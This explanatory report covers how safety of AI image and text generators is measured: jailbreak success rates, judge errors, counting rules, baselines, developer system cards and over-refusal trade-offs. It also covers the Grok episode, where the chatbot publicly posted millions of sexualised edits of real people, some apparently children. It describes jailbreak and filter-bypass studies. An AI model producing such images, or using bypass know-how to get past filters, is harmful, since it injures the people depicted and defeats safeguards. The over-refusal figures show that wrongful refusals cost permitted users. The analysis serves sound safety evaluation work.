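Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for a meaningful comparison. "Conceptual coherence" requires that the quantities the two rates estimate match well enough for comparing them to support the claim. "Measurement validity" requires that each rate measure its quantity accurately. Even with perfect human judges, two teams fail the first condition if one counts images and the other counts prompts. They fail the second if both want the share of prompts that yield a bloody picture but one uses a nudity detector as its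 judge.

Checking the first condition requires stating each quantity in full: the criterion of success, the population of requests, the test conditions (such as what the attacker knows and may change) and the rule for turning several attempts into one result per request. A precise criterion can still be irrelevant to safety. For example, a study could define an undesirable answer as one containing the word "hibiscus".

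The choice of prompts can also undermine a comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed 160 supposedly harmful prompts from an earlier study. Even without alteration, these prompts had succeeded 31% to 52% of the time in that study, depending on the model. One of the "adult content" prompts asked how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. Of the ten political prompts, they considered one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two harmless. A high success rate on such prompts is weak evidence that a model is unsafe.

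All these examples come from language models that answer in text, but the reasoning about quantities also applies to image generators. So does the arithmetic below, because it needs only yes-or-no verdicts. A language model's answers vary when its "temperature", a setting for randomness, is above zero. Similarly, an image generator's pictures vary because it starts from different random noise. The simplest text judge counts every answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, much as a bypass rate does not depend on what the picture shows. The error rates of text judges do not apply to image generators, because judging whether an answer is useful to a criminal is a different task from judging a picture.

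### Any of four images

Many image services return several pictures per prompt, so a study needs a rule for combining them. *Low-Effort Jailbreak Attacks Against Text-to-Image Safety Filters* (2026) uses a rate called ASR-4, the share of prompts for which at least one of four images gets past the filters and shows restricted content. If each image has a 20% chance of being harmful, independently of the others, all four are harmless with probability 0.8⁴ = 0.41, and at least one is harmful with probability 0.59. Other rules give other results from the same generator:

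| Rule for calling a prompt successful | Success rate if each image has a 20% chance |
|---|---|
| The only image is harmful | 20% |
| At least one of four is harmful | 59% |
| At least two of four are harmful | 18% |
| All four are harmful | 0.2% |
| At least one of ten is harmful | 89% |

A reader can't convert one of these rates directly into another, because some prompts give harmful images more often than others. If a fifth of the prompts always gave harmful images and the rest never did, the single-image rate and the "any of four" rate would both be 20%. With an average of 20% per image, the "any of four" rate can be anywhere from 20% to 59%, as long as the images for a given prompt are independent draws. The percentages that Xue and colleagues reported for single images and for prompts also show harmful images concentrated in some of the prompts.

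Chouldechova and colleagues found a much larger mismatch in a well-known comparison of two ways to get harmful answers from Llama 2. Generation Exploitation had a success rate of 89%, and GCG had 31%. GCG got one final answer per request, while Generation Exploitation got 392, eight under each of 49 settings, and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge. If a single answer has just a 1% chance of success, the probability that at least one of 392 succeeds is 1 − 0.99³⁹² = 98%. These rates therefore can't be used to determine which method is more effective per attempt.

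Chouldechova and colleagues then tested how much the settings mattered by collecting 49 answers to each of 100 requests under every setting. The success rate for single answers stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 rose with the temperature. More randomness lowered the chance of success for many requests but raised it for others from practically zero to slightly above zero, which can be enough to produce a success in 49 tries. For the same reason, an image generator that produces more varied pictures could do worse on an "any of" measure without producing more harmful pictures on average.

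Repeated attempts can also make an attack seem more effective than it is. An earlier study gave 17 attack methods about 50 tries per request but compared them with a single try at the unaltered request. Chouldechova and colleagues gave the unaltered requests 50 tries too, at a high temperature, and 83% of them succeeded on Llama 2 7B. The best of the 17 methods had reached 88%, and most were below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the 83% and the 88% are only roughly comparable, but an attack given 50 tries clearly needs a baseline with 50 tries.

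*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) showed that the number of attempts can reverse a ranking of attack methods. The study tested eight methods on three open language models, using the same 50 harmful requests. On the model Vicuna, the rewriting attack succeeded on 64% of requests and DeepInception on 32%, but rewriting was allowed up to 25 answers per request and DeepInception only one. When both were allowed up to five, DeepInception succeeded on 66% and rewriting on 16%. The change also reduced rewriting from five separate searches to one, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal.

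### How a judge's errors change the rate

Chouldechova and colleagues also derive what an imperfect judge will report on average. Let a be the true rate, the share of images that really are harmful, and let TPR and FPR be the judge's true-positive and false-positive rates. The expected reported rate adds the flags on harmful images to those on harmless ones, which make up 1 − a of the total:

reported rate = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

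The measured share of hateful images can depend heavily on the classifier. In UnsafeBench, Qu and colleagues report a TPR of 0.694 and an FPR of 0.166 for Q16 on hateful images, and a TPR of 0.856 and an FPR of 0.425 for GPT-4V. If 10% of a generator's images are hateful, Q16 should flag about 22% of all the images (0.694 × 0.10 + 0.166 × 0.90 = 0.219) and GPT-4V about 47% (0.856 × 0.10 + 0.425 × 0.90 = 0.468).

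| True rate | Reported by Q16 | Reported by GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% | 42.5% |
| 10% | 21.9% | 46.8% |
| 20% | 27.2% | 51.1% |
| 40% | 37.7% | 59.7% |

Two studies of the same generator could therefore publish 22% and 47% without either miscalculating. Both judges also make differences look smaller. When the true rate doubles from 10% to 20%, each reported rate rises by only four or five percentage points. At low true rates, most flags are false alarms, so the false-positive rate affects the reported rate more than the share of harmful images the judge misses.

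Counting prompts instead of images makes false alarms more common, because each extra image is another chance for one. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge with a false-positive rate of 1% would wrongly count 39.5% of requests as successes if it got 50 independent chances per request. If a generator produces four pictures per prompt, none of them hateful, and the judge's errors are independent, Q16 would flag at least one picture for 52% of the prompts (1 − 0.834⁴) and GPT-4V for 89%. Real errors on the same prompt are probably related, since a judge may misread all four pictures of the same medieval banner, so the real figures are probably lower. Still, researchers who have checked a judge only on single images need to check it again if they use it to pick the worst of several.

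### Correcting the rate, and why the correction fails

If TPR and FPR are known, the formula can be solved for the true rate:

a = (reported rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For Q16 this gives (0.219 − 0.166) / (0.694 − 0.166) = 0.053 / 0.528 = 10%. For GPT-4V it gives (0.468 − 0.425) / (0.856 − 0.425) = 0.043 / 0.431 = 10%. The correction removes the difference between the two judges' results.

In practice, researchers only have estimates of the error rates. Q16's false-positive rate of 16.6% comes from 830 harmless images, so by chance alone the true rate could be anywhere from about 14% to 19%. The corrected rate is 14% if the false-positive rate is 14%, but 6% if it is 19%. Small errors change the corrected rate this much because the correction divides a small difference by a number well below 1.

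A more serious problem is that the error rates may not apply to the images in the study. Suppose a study uses Q16 to compare two generators. Generator A produces images much like those in UnsafeBench, while generator B tends to produce heraldry and uniforms, which Q16 more often misclassifies as hateful.

| | Generator A | Generator B |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 10% | 5% |
| Q16's actual false-positive rate | 16.6% | 25% |
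| Rate that Q16 reports | 21.9% | 27.2% |
| Rate after correction with the UnsafeBench figures | 10% | 20% |

Generator B produces half as many hateful images as A, but Q16 flags B's images at a higher rate. The correction makes the comparison worse because it counts all of B's extra false alarms as hateful images.

A judge that is equally accurate on two systems can still make one look more harmful when both are equally harmful. In an example by Chouldechova and colleagues, half of each system's answers are harmful and the judge is 80% accurate on both, yet it flags 46% of the first system's answers as harmful and 60% of the second's. These figures imply that it flags 76% of harmful and 16% of harmless answers from the first system, but 90% and 30% from the second.

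Such differences occurred in a study cited by Chouldechova and colleagues, in which both judges often mistook a particular safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for harm but rarely made this mistake with other models. With images, the prompt set can also cause such differences, since LAION's detector raises more false alarms for pictures of women than for pictures of men. Bypass methods can too, if one tends to produce painterly pictures or grids and another produces ordinary photographs.

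The remedy is to have people label a sample of images from each generator and each bypass method, and to calculate the judge's error rates separately for each. One correction is enough if the error rates are similar, but otherwise each group needs its own.

### Six judges on the same answers

Several 2026 studies of language models measured how much results depend on the judge. In *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, Mu (2026) ran six published judges on two sets of answers that people had already labelled. JailbreakQR has 400 answers, including refusals, and Mu counted partial successes as successes. JailMeter-Eva excludes refusals and has 330 answers, 73 of them labelled successful. Five of the judges are instructions for a general language model, and Mu used the same model for all five so that differences between them would come from the instructions and procedures.

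The judge JADES, which splits a request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each, agreed with people most often on both sets. Its F1 on JailbreakQR was 92.5%. StrongReject, which rates how specific and convincing an answer is, scored 89.8%, and JailbreakBench, which gives one overall verdict, scored 81.2%. The counts below for JailMeter-Eva are calculated from the published percentages.

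| Judge | Successes found, of 73 | Failures wrongly counted, of 257 | Success rate it would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 73 | 0 | 22.1% |
| JADES | 67 | 10 | 23.3% |
| StrongReject | 65 | 15 | 24.2% |
| JailbreakBench | 55 | 30 | 25.8% |

JailbreakBench made three times as many errors as JADES, yet the success rates they would give differ by only 2.5 percentage points, because many of JailbreakBench's misses and false alarms cancel out. They would cancel less if, for example, only 5% of the answers were successful. With the same error rates, JADES would then give a success rate of about 8% and JailbreakBench about 15%. Two judges can therefore give similar success rates in one study and different ones in another.

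The same researchers built JADES and JailbreakQR, so JADES's score on JailbreakQR may partly reflect a shared idea of what counts as success. Its lead on JailMeter-Eva is better evidence, because that dataset came with a competing judge. Mu also notes that the shared language model was not the one each judge's developers had used, so the results compare the methods rather than the judges as released.

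### The baseline in the MLCommons benchmark

MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs shared tests of AI systems, tried to make rates comparable in a different way, by measuring how much an attack changes a system's behaviour. For *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) selected 264 prompts, 24 for each of 11 kinds of harm, and sent them to eight open language models, both in plain form and with attacks applied. The same judge assessed both sets of answers. The "Resilience Gap" is the share of safe answers to the plain prompts minus the share under attack.

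Across all systems, the share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% without attacks to 18.65% under attack. The rate under attack is much easier to interpret alongside the baseline. For violent crime, the share rose from 1.56% to 16.67%, so the attacks account for nearly all of the unsafe answers. For sexual content, it fell from 20.31% to 17.67%. A reader who saw only the rates under attack would think the attacks had worked about equally well in both categories.

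The pairing also removes some of the judge's error. If TPR and FPR are the same with and without the attack, the false alarms partly cancel in the subtraction, and the reported gap is the true gap multiplied by TPR − FPR. The reported gap is then too small but has the right sign.

It is doubtful that the error rates are the same. On 859 answers that people had labelled, the MLCommons judge missed 16.4% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. According to the formula, a judge with those error rates would flag at least 37.9% of answers even if every answer were safe. But on the benchmark it flagged 11.08% and 18.65%, and solving for the true rates gives impossible values of −59% and −42%. The false-positive rate must have been much lower on the benchmark's answers than on the labelled ones, perhaps because the benchmark contained more plain refusals, which are easy to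 judge.

This shows that error rates measured on one set of answers may not transfer even within a single project. It also weakens the evidence for the gap. Maple and colleagues say that answers to attacks are harder to judge than answers to plain prompts. If the judge wrongly flagged 5% of the safe answers to plain prompts and 13% of the safe answers to attacks, that difference alone would produce a gap of more than seven points.

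The benchmark also grades each system by dividing its unsafe rate by that of a fixed reference system, but this division does not cancel the judge's false alarms. Suppose the true rates are 20% for the system and 5% for the reference, a ratio of 4, which would earn the lowest grade, "Poor". If the judge catches 90% of unsafe answers and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones, the measured rates would be 26% and 14%. The ratio would fall to 1.9, and the grade would improve to "Fair".

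Maple and colleagues warn against comparing their own results across versions. For systems that take and produce text, the average gap fell from 19.8 points in version 0.5 to 7.57 in version 1.0. The systems, prompts, attacks and judge all changed between the two versions, so the drop doesn't show that models became safer. Three of the large systems had negative gaps in version 1.0. They may have recognised the attacks or failed to understand the altered prompts, or the judge may have misread their answers.

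### Baselines for image generators

*T2I-RiskyPrompt* (2025) provides a similar baseline for images. It tests prompts for risky pictures on Stable Diffusion 1.4 behind several filters, and includes results without any attack. It reports a "risk ratio", where a higher value means that more risky content got through:

| Filter | Average over all categories | Explicit pornography | Blood | Political figures |
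|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Text classifier (NSFW-T) | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Image classifier (NSFW-I) | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Q16 | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.82 |

Suppose an attack reaches a ratio of 0.70 behind both the keyword list and the image classifier. It has raised the ratio by 0.68 behind the keyword list but by only 0.03 behind the image classifier, because most of the prompts already got through without the attack. The averages also don't show which kinds of content each filter stops. The image classifier stops most explicit pornography but little else, while Q16 stops most images of blood but lets most explicit pornography through. Bypass results on sexual and violent prompts may therefore have very different baselines, even with the same filter.

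Jin, Weng and colleagues (2025) developed *JailbreakDiffBench*, which is probably the closest image counterpart to the shared text benchmarks. They argue that the robustness of image generators is difficult to assess because evaluation is not standardised. Their benchmark contains prompts and images with human labels, one procedure for testing filters and another for comparing attacks. It also has a public leaderboard where other researchers can submit sets of attack prompts, though they call the benchmark an initial step.

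A shared benchmark makes bypass results easier to compare. If every team uses the same generator, filters and judge, differences in those can't explain a difference between two results. But the judge's error rates can still vary with the attack, and results remain hard to compare if one team made a thousand attempts to find each prompt and another made ten.

### Whether rankings survive a change of judge

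Readers who only want to know which filter is strongest or which generator is riskiest may not need the true rate, since a judge that reports 47% instead of 10% may still put them in the right order. According to the formula, a higher true rate always leads to a higher expected reported rate if the judge flags harmful images more often than harmless ones and its error rates are the same for everything it judges. The differences between the rates shrink, however, so a study needs more images to detect them.

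*Dynamic Defense Profiling Enables Cognitive Jailbreak of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) reports how often one attack succeeded against six defences, measured first with NudeNet and then with a classifier from Falconsai. These results can be used to test whether the choice of classifier changes the measured success rate for images.

| Defence | Success rate with NudeNet | Success rate with Falconsai's classifier |
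|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | 100% | 84.2% |
| Image filter using CLIP | 98.9% | 84.2% |
| Text matching | 93.7% | 84.2% |
| Text classifier | 80.0% | 86.3% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 55.8% | 58.9% |
| ESD | 36.8% | 38.9% |

The paper calls the trends consistent, and the large differences are, since the attack succeeds much less often against Safe Latent Diffusion and ESD, a concept erasure method, with either judge. But the text classifier stopped the attack more often than the other three filters according to NudeNet, and less often than them according to Falconsai's classifier. The second difference is tiny. All the percentages fit a total of 95 cases, so success rates of 86.3% and 84.2% would be 82 and 80 cases. Falconsai's results are therefore not a good basis for ranking the four filters.

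Nguyen and colleagues ran a larger test with text, using three judges: a search for refusal phrases, a trained classifier, and the language model Qwen3 with StrongReject's instructions. Each model's average covers its results for the eight attacks.

| | Refusal phrases | Trained classifier | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, all attacks | 86.8% | 27.5% | 47.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, all attacks | 73.5% | 17.8% | 23.3% |
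| Llama 2, all attacks | 44.8% | 14.8% | 10.0% |
| Low-resource languages, all models | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Persuasive prompts, all models | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| DeepInception, all models | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |

The three models rank in the same order with every judge, but the order of the attacks depends on the judge. The low-resource language attack ranks first of eight with the phrase search and the trained classifier, but last with Qwen3. Nguyen and colleagues read the answers from Vicuna that the trained scorer had selected, and found that 31 of 50 only translated the request back into English, neither refusing it nor helping with it.

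The models' order may be more stable because each average covers the same eight attacks. If a judge scores one attack too high, the averages of all three models rise. When the attacks are compared with each other, the error isn't offset. But the models' order could also be more stable because there are only three models and the gaps between them are fairly large.

Qwen3's ranking may also be wrong. It put persuasive prompts first, but a Qwen3 model had helped to write those prompts, and Nguyen and colleagues did not test the judge against independent labels. They also sent each of the 50 unaltered requests 100 times to Llama 2. The phrase search found at least one success for every request, the trained classifier for 80% and Qwen3 for 50%. One of the researchers, reading informally, put the figure at about 42%. This supports Qwen3 over the phrase search but does not measure the error rate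 of either.

A change of judge is least likely to change a ranking when the gaps between methods are large and the methods produce similar kinds of output. Researchers can check whether a ranking holds by scoring the same images with a second judge of a different design. If the order changes, they should report the methods as indistinguishable until people have labelled a sample, instead of choosing the judge whose order looks more plausible.

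### What a report must state

Some differences between studies can't be corrected afterwards. Maple and colleagues couldn't reproduce several published success rates, partly because the original papers used different definitions of success: that the model did not refuse, that it made a real attempt to answer, or that it fulfilled the harmful request. Chouldechova and colleagues found that definitions are often ambiguous and that the published code often omits the calculation.

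The following record, for an invented image study, adapts recommendations from Chouldechova and colleagues and from Nguyen and colleagues.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| What counts as harmful | Visible wounds or corpses, including in paintings; the full policy is in an appendix |
| The prompts and how the researchers chose them | 200 requests for violent scenes, all of which two people agreed would break the policy |
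| The system and its filters | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large with a named prompt filter and no image filter |
| The attempts allowed | Up to ten rewritten versions per request, stopping when one passes; four images from that version |
| The counting rule | Share of all 200 requests for which at least one of the four images is harmful |
| The judge | Model version, threshold and instructions; it sees the image but not the prompt |
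| Whether the judge also guided the attack | No; a different classifier chose among the rewritten versions |
| The judge's errors | True-positive and false-positive rates for each attack, from 300 human labels per attack |
| The baseline | The 200 unaltered requests, with as many attempts and images as the attack |
| The uncertainty | Results of five complete runs, and an interval that treats requests, not images, as the independent units |

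The record should include the stopping rule because it affects which images are generated. A search that stops at the first prompt version to pass the filter may miss a later one that would have produced a more harmful image.

It would help most if researchers also published one row of data per image, with the request number, each filter's decision, the judge's score and any human label. They could do this even when the images are too harmful to release. Other researchers could then convert an "any of four" rate into a rate for single images, apply a different threshold, or compare two attacks using only the requests on which both were tested.

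## What developers report about their own image generators

OpenAI can judge the images that its filters block, and it publishes some of the results in the system cards for its image models. Its September 2026 card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 covers two versions of the model, Sunburst and Flare.

### The generator and the whole system

A generator tested alone shows how often it draws something that breaks the rules. A test of the whole system shows how often such a picture would also get past the filters. OpenAI tested the whole system, with filters based on those for Images 2.0. It wrote prompts designed to produce violations, and automated labels sorted the results into three outcomes:

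| System | Safe image | Unsafe image blocked | Unsafe image not blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images 2.5 Sunburst | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% |
| Images 2.5 Flare | 79.4% | 19.2% | 1.41% |
| Images 2.0, for comparison | 75.2% | 23.1% | 1.64% |

The middle column is slightly unclear. Its heading in the card implies that the blocked images were unsafe, but the column is defined only as prompts that the filters blocked and for which no image appeared. If the heading is right, Sunburst's generator produced violations for 23.0% of the prompts, and the filters stopped 95% of them. If the column also includes harmless requests blocked by mistake, both percentages are too high.

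The card doesn't give the number of prompts, but readers can estimate it for each category. For sexual content, the three systems failed to block 0.52%, 1.04% and 2.07%. The smallest total that fits these figures is 193 prompts, with one, two and four failures. The table below applies the same reasoning to the other categories, and assumes that everything the filters blocked was unsafe.

| Category | Prompts | Unsafe images from Sunburst before filtering | Share of these that the filters stopped | Failures, Sunburst | Failures, Images 2.0 |
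|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 193 | 90% | 99% | 1 | 4 |
| Hate | about 278 | 12% | 97% | 1 | 1 |
| Violence and gore | 467 | 17% | 96% | 3 | 9 |
| Extremism | 39 | 15% | 100% | 0 | 1 |
| Self-harm | 265 | 23% | 95% | 3 | 4 |
| Political | 282 | 10% | 96% | 1 | 3 |
| Abuse | 118 | 27% | 94% | 2 | 3 |
| Wrongdoing | 245 | 13% | 78% | 7 | 6 |
| Other | about 913 | 26% | 94% | 15 | 19 |

Sexual content was by far the worst category when OpenAI tested the generator without filters. With the filters, wrongdoing has the highest failure rate, at 2.86%, although the generator alone produced relatively few violations in that category. Nudity may be easier for a filter to recognise than wrongdoing, which can depend on what someone intends to do with a picture.

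These failures are too few to show much progress between versions. OpenAI compared the systems with McNemar's test, which takes only the prompts where their results differed and tests whether those split more unevenly than coin tosses would. For sexual content, the most favourable case for Sunburst is that its one failure was also among the four for Images 2.0, leaving three prompts on which only Images 2.0 failed. Three coin tosses all land the same way with probability 2 × 0.5³ = 0.25, so the drop from four failures to one could easily be chance.

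OpenAI found no significant difference in failures for any category. The drop in violence failures from nine to three would have been significant (p = 0.03) if all three of Sunburst's failures had been among Images 2.0's nine. So, if the counts are right, Sunburst must have failed on at least one violent prompt that Images 2.0 had passed.

The automated labels are a larger source of uncertainty. If 1% of the images labelled safe were violations that the filters would have let through, Sunburst's failure rate would be 1.9% instead of 1.1%. OpenAI acknowledges that the labels may contain errors but doesn't compare them with human labels in the card.

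For biology and cybersecurity, OpenAI tested the generator's own capabilities. It took questions from its tests for language models, prompted the generator to draw an image containing its reasoning and a final answer, and graded only the answer. Neither version reached the company's threshold for High capability. OpenAI still filters for biological risk as a precaution. It describes this filter's recall and precision as comparable to those of its text-based systems, but gives no figures.

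### Over-refusal

OpenAI could reduce the 1.09% to zero by blocking every request, so a safety rate is incomplete without the over-refusal rate, which is the share of permitted requests that the system blocks. The Images 2.5 card doesn't include an over-refusal rate. The 77% figure for safe images doesn't show how the system treats ordinary users either, because OpenAI designed all the prompts to produce violations.

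Suppose a prompt filter scores 100 forbidden and 100 permitted requests, and every forbidden request that passes yields a violating image. The developer can choose among these thresholds:

| The filter blocks requests that score above | Violating images | Permitted requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (all of them) | 0 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 6 |
| 0.8 | 30 | 1 |
| 1 (none of them) | 100 | 0 |

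Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.2 prevents six violating images but causes 19 more wrongful refusals. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what the images show. Most people would accept many wrongful refusals to prevent sexual images of children, but far fewer to prevent religious satire, which OpenAI includes in its "Other" category.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) describes tests of an earlier image generator. Outside testers, some from the company Scale AI, tried to obtain images that broke OpenAI's rules, using any evasion tactics they liked. OpenAI turned thousands of their conversations into an automated test of its filters and reported results with and without refusals by the chat model, which can decline a request before it reaches the generator.

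The chat model's refusals reduced the violation rate from 4.5% to 2.9% but raised the wrongful refusal rate from 5.9% to 14.4%. If each rate covered 1,000 requests, this would mean 16 fewer violations and 85 more wrongful refusals.

The number of wrongful refusals for each violation prevented could be much higher in ordinary use, where most requests are harmless. If one request in 100 were forbidden and the same rates applied, 100,000 requests would lead to 16 fewer violations and about 8,400 more wrongful refusals. The 8,400 is probably too high, because the harmless requests in these conversations were likely closer to breaking the rules than a request for a birthday card would be.

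A better filter can improve both rates. In the threshold example, a new filter that let through only two violating images and refused only six permitted requests would be at least as good on both counts as the old filter with its threshold at either 0.2 or 0.5. Improving one rate without worsening the other is called a Pareto improvement. OpenAI claims that its language model GPT-6 Astra improves on GPT-5.6 Sol in both rates. If a developer publishes only its violation rate, readers can't tell whether it built a better filter or just lowered the threshold.

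### Why the figures don't form a trend

| Test | Who wrote the prompts | Number tested | Violations that got through |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o image generation, with chat refusals | Outside testers | Thousands of conversations | 2.9% |
| Images 2.0, in its own card | OpenAI | 3,112 images | 0.87% |
| Images 2.0, in the Images 2.5 card | OpenAI | Not given | 1.64% |
| Images 2.5 Sunburst | OpenAI | Not given | 1.09% |
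| Images 2.5 Flare | OpenAI | Not given | 1.41% |
| Images 2.6 Sunburst | OpenAI | 3,077 prompts | 1.72% |
| Images 2.6 Flare | OpenAI | 3,077 prompts | 2.14% |

Images 2.0 has two results, and the second is almost twice the first. The first, 0.87%, represents the 27 violations that both filters would have missed in OpenAI's original test. OpenAI doesn't explain the difference. It may have used other prompts, or its labels may have changed. The Images 2.5 card describes a shift from matching images against a list of categories towards assessing the risk of real harm, so the two tests may have defined violations differently. OpenAI's direct comparison puts Sunburst slightly ahead of Images 2.0, although comparing Sunburst's 1.09% with the original 0.87% would make the newer model look worse.

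The Images 2.6 figures come from Arab48's *تشات جي بي تي" يحصل على أدوات جديدة لإنشاء الصور المتحركة وتحريرها* (2026), an Arabic news report on OpenAI's card. They are higher than the figures for Images 2.5, but OpenAI tested both models again on new prompts and found no significant overall difference. At its earlier failure rate of 1.41%, Images 2.5 Flare would have had about 43 failures in the new test, compared with 66 for Images 2.6 Flare, and that difference would have been significant under McNemar's test. Images 2.5 Flare therefore probably did worse in the new test than in the one reported in its own card, which suggests that the new test was harder.

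None of these percentages estimates how many violating images people receive, because ordinary users rarely send prompts like those in the test. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports that people create 4 billion images a week with its image tools. Multiplying this by 1.72% gives 69 million, but that is not a reliable estimate of weekly violations.

Images 2.6 can also make short animations, which are harder to judge. According to Arab48, OpenAI warns that a violation can come from the movement or order of the frames even when each frame is harmless. A judge that examines frames separately, as NudeNet would, can't detect such a violation. OpenAI added controls for animations, some stricter than those for still images, but says these violations remain hard to detect.

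### Developers' rates and academic bypass rates

An academic study could report a 78% attack success rate from the same Images 2.5 test that gave OpenAI's figure of 1.09%. Assuming that every safe image reached the user, Sunburst returned a picture for 78% of the prompts, which is its bypass rate. Of those pictures, 1.4% were violations.

OpenAI's prompts were also fixed, while many bypass methods keep rewriting a request until it works, and an attacker can learn from each refusal.

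OpenAI counts some depictions of religious figures and compromising pictures of real people as violations, but a nudity detector would miss these if everyone in them were clothed. Academic classifiers can also flag content that a developer allows. For example, LlavaGuard flagged most of the images that Google's violence policy permitted.

XSafeAI's *A Safety Report* gives outside results for two other companies' generators. On the T2ISafety benchmark, Google's Nano Banana Pro had a safe rate of 52% and ByteDance's Seedream 4.5 had 40%. For OpenAI, 98.9% of prompts ended in a safe image or a block. The higher figure doesn't show that OpenAI's generator is safer, because the prompts, judges and rules differed.

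XSafeAI also found that Nano Banana Pro tends to draw a milder version of what was requested, while Seedream either blocks the request or produces a very harmful image. A single safe rate doesn't show this difference. OpenAI's three outcomes would partly show it, since a milder image would count as safe and a refusal as blocked, but they don't grade how harmful the unsafe images are.

The Images 2.5 card doesn't include the prompts or images, and OpenAI doesn't say why. Publishing the prompts could help people evade the filters. Developers might also tune their systems to a public test, and a good score would then mean little. OpenAI could still give independent researchers private access to the prompts and images, so that they could check the automated labels on the images it counted as safe.

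They would need to check a fairly large sample. If they found no violations in 300 of those images, the true share of violations could still be about 1%, enough to raise Sunburst's failure rate from 1.1% to 1.9%. If they found none in 1,500, the upper limit would be about 0.2%. To measure over-refusal, they would also need a set of permitted requests and a record of which ones the system blocked.

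## Counting the sexualised images Grok made in eleven days

OpenAI's tests don't cover ordinary use, where outsiders can rarely count the harmful images people receive because most image services deliver images privately. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, was an exception. When someone asks its account on the social network X to alter a picture, it posts the result publicly.

In late December 2025, Musk announced that X users could have Grok edit any picture on the site with one click. From 29 December, many users asked it to undress people in photographs or put them in bikinis. Most of the targets were women, and some were children. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), in the New York Times, reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December, up from 311,762 in the nine days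 before. X limited the feature to paying users on 8 or 9 January (accounts differ) and added restrictions on undressing people on 14 January.

### Scaling up from 20,000 images

The most quoted estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026). The center, a British nonprofit, took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok made between 29 December and 8 January. It counted an image as sexualised if it was photorealistic and showed any of the following:

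- a person in a sexual position, angle or situation
- a person in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing
- sexual fluids

An AI tool sorted the images with an F1 score of 95%. Red Hot Cyber's *The Grok scandal* (2026) identifies the tool as OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, a small general-purpose model. To identify images of children, the center used an AI-assisted process and then had people check whether the person shown was clearly under 18.

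| | Images in the sample | Share | Estimate for all of Grok's images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexualised, any age | 12,995 | 65.0% | 3,002,712 |
| Sexualised, likely a child | 101 | 0.5% | 23,338 |

The last column is the share multiplied by the total number of images, which must have been about 4.62 million before rounding. Each sampled image therefore represents about 231 images on X. One more or one fewer image of a child in the sample would have changed the estimate of 23,338 by about 231, so the estimate is not precise to its last digits.

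A different random sample would have given slightly different counts. For the sexualised images, the 95% interval is 65.0% plus or minus 0.7 percentage points, or 2.97 to 3.03 million images. For the images of children, the Wilson interval runs from 0.42% to 0.61%, or roughly 19,000 to 28,000 images. The estimate for children is much less certain relative to its size because it depends on only 101 images. Halving the width of its interval would take a sample of about 80,000 images.

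Both estimates also depend on the total, so if the 4.6 million were 5% too high, both would be 5% too high, however large the sample. The New York Times got its total of 4.4 million images in nine days from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X. That fits well with the center's 4.6 million in eleven days.

### Errors that a larger sample would not remove

The tool's F1 of 95% leaves more room for error in the count than the sampling does, because a tool that flags too many images can have the same F1 as one that flags too few. Suppose the tool's F1 on the sample was also 95%. If all its errors were false alarms, its precision was 90.5%, and 11,757 of the 12,995 flagged images were sexualised. If all its errors were misses, the sample contained 14,363 sexualised images.

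| Kind of error | True share | All of Grok's images |
|---|---|---|
| Only false alarms | 59% | 2.7 million |
| As many misses as false alarms | 65% | 3.0 million |
| Only misses | 72% | 3.3 million |

This range is about ten times as wide as the one from sampling. The real errors probably went in both directions, which would put the true share nearer the middle. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* also suggests some caution because an AI tool did the labelling.

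The definition could change the estimate even more. If a third of the flagged images met the definition only because they showed someone in ordinary swimwear, a study that didn't count swimwear would have estimated 2.0 million images instead of 3.0 million, even with a perfect classifier.

It is reasonable to count swimwear, since putting strangers in bikinis was a large part of the abuse. But the same rule would also count a picture made when a swimwear model asked Grok to change the background of her own photograph. The center's definition is based on what the picture shows, while many of these pictures were harmful because the person in them had not agreed to them.

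The types of clothing a study counts also affect whether the problem seems to have gone away. Conger and colleagues found that after the January restrictions Grok largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. A study that looked only for bikinis would have found a large improvement, while the center's definition would still count the swimsuits.

### False alarms in a rare category

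The same error rate would affect the two estimates very differently. If the AI tool wrongly flagged 1% of the images that were not sexualised, it would add about 70 false alarms to nearly 13,000 flags, an increase of about 0.5%. But about 19,900 images in the sample did not show a sexualised child. Wrongly flagging 1% of those would add 199 images to the 101 that did, almost tripling the estimate.

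The next table shows the same calculation for several invented false-positive rates, assuming that the tool finds all 101 real cases and that nobody checks its flags.

| False-positive rate | False alarms | Images flagged | Estimate for all of Grok's images | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 20 | 121 | 28,000 | 83% |
| 0.5% | 99 | 200 | 46,000 | 50% |
| 1% | 199 | 300 | 69,000 | 34% |
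| 5% | 995 | 1,096 | 253,000 | 9% |

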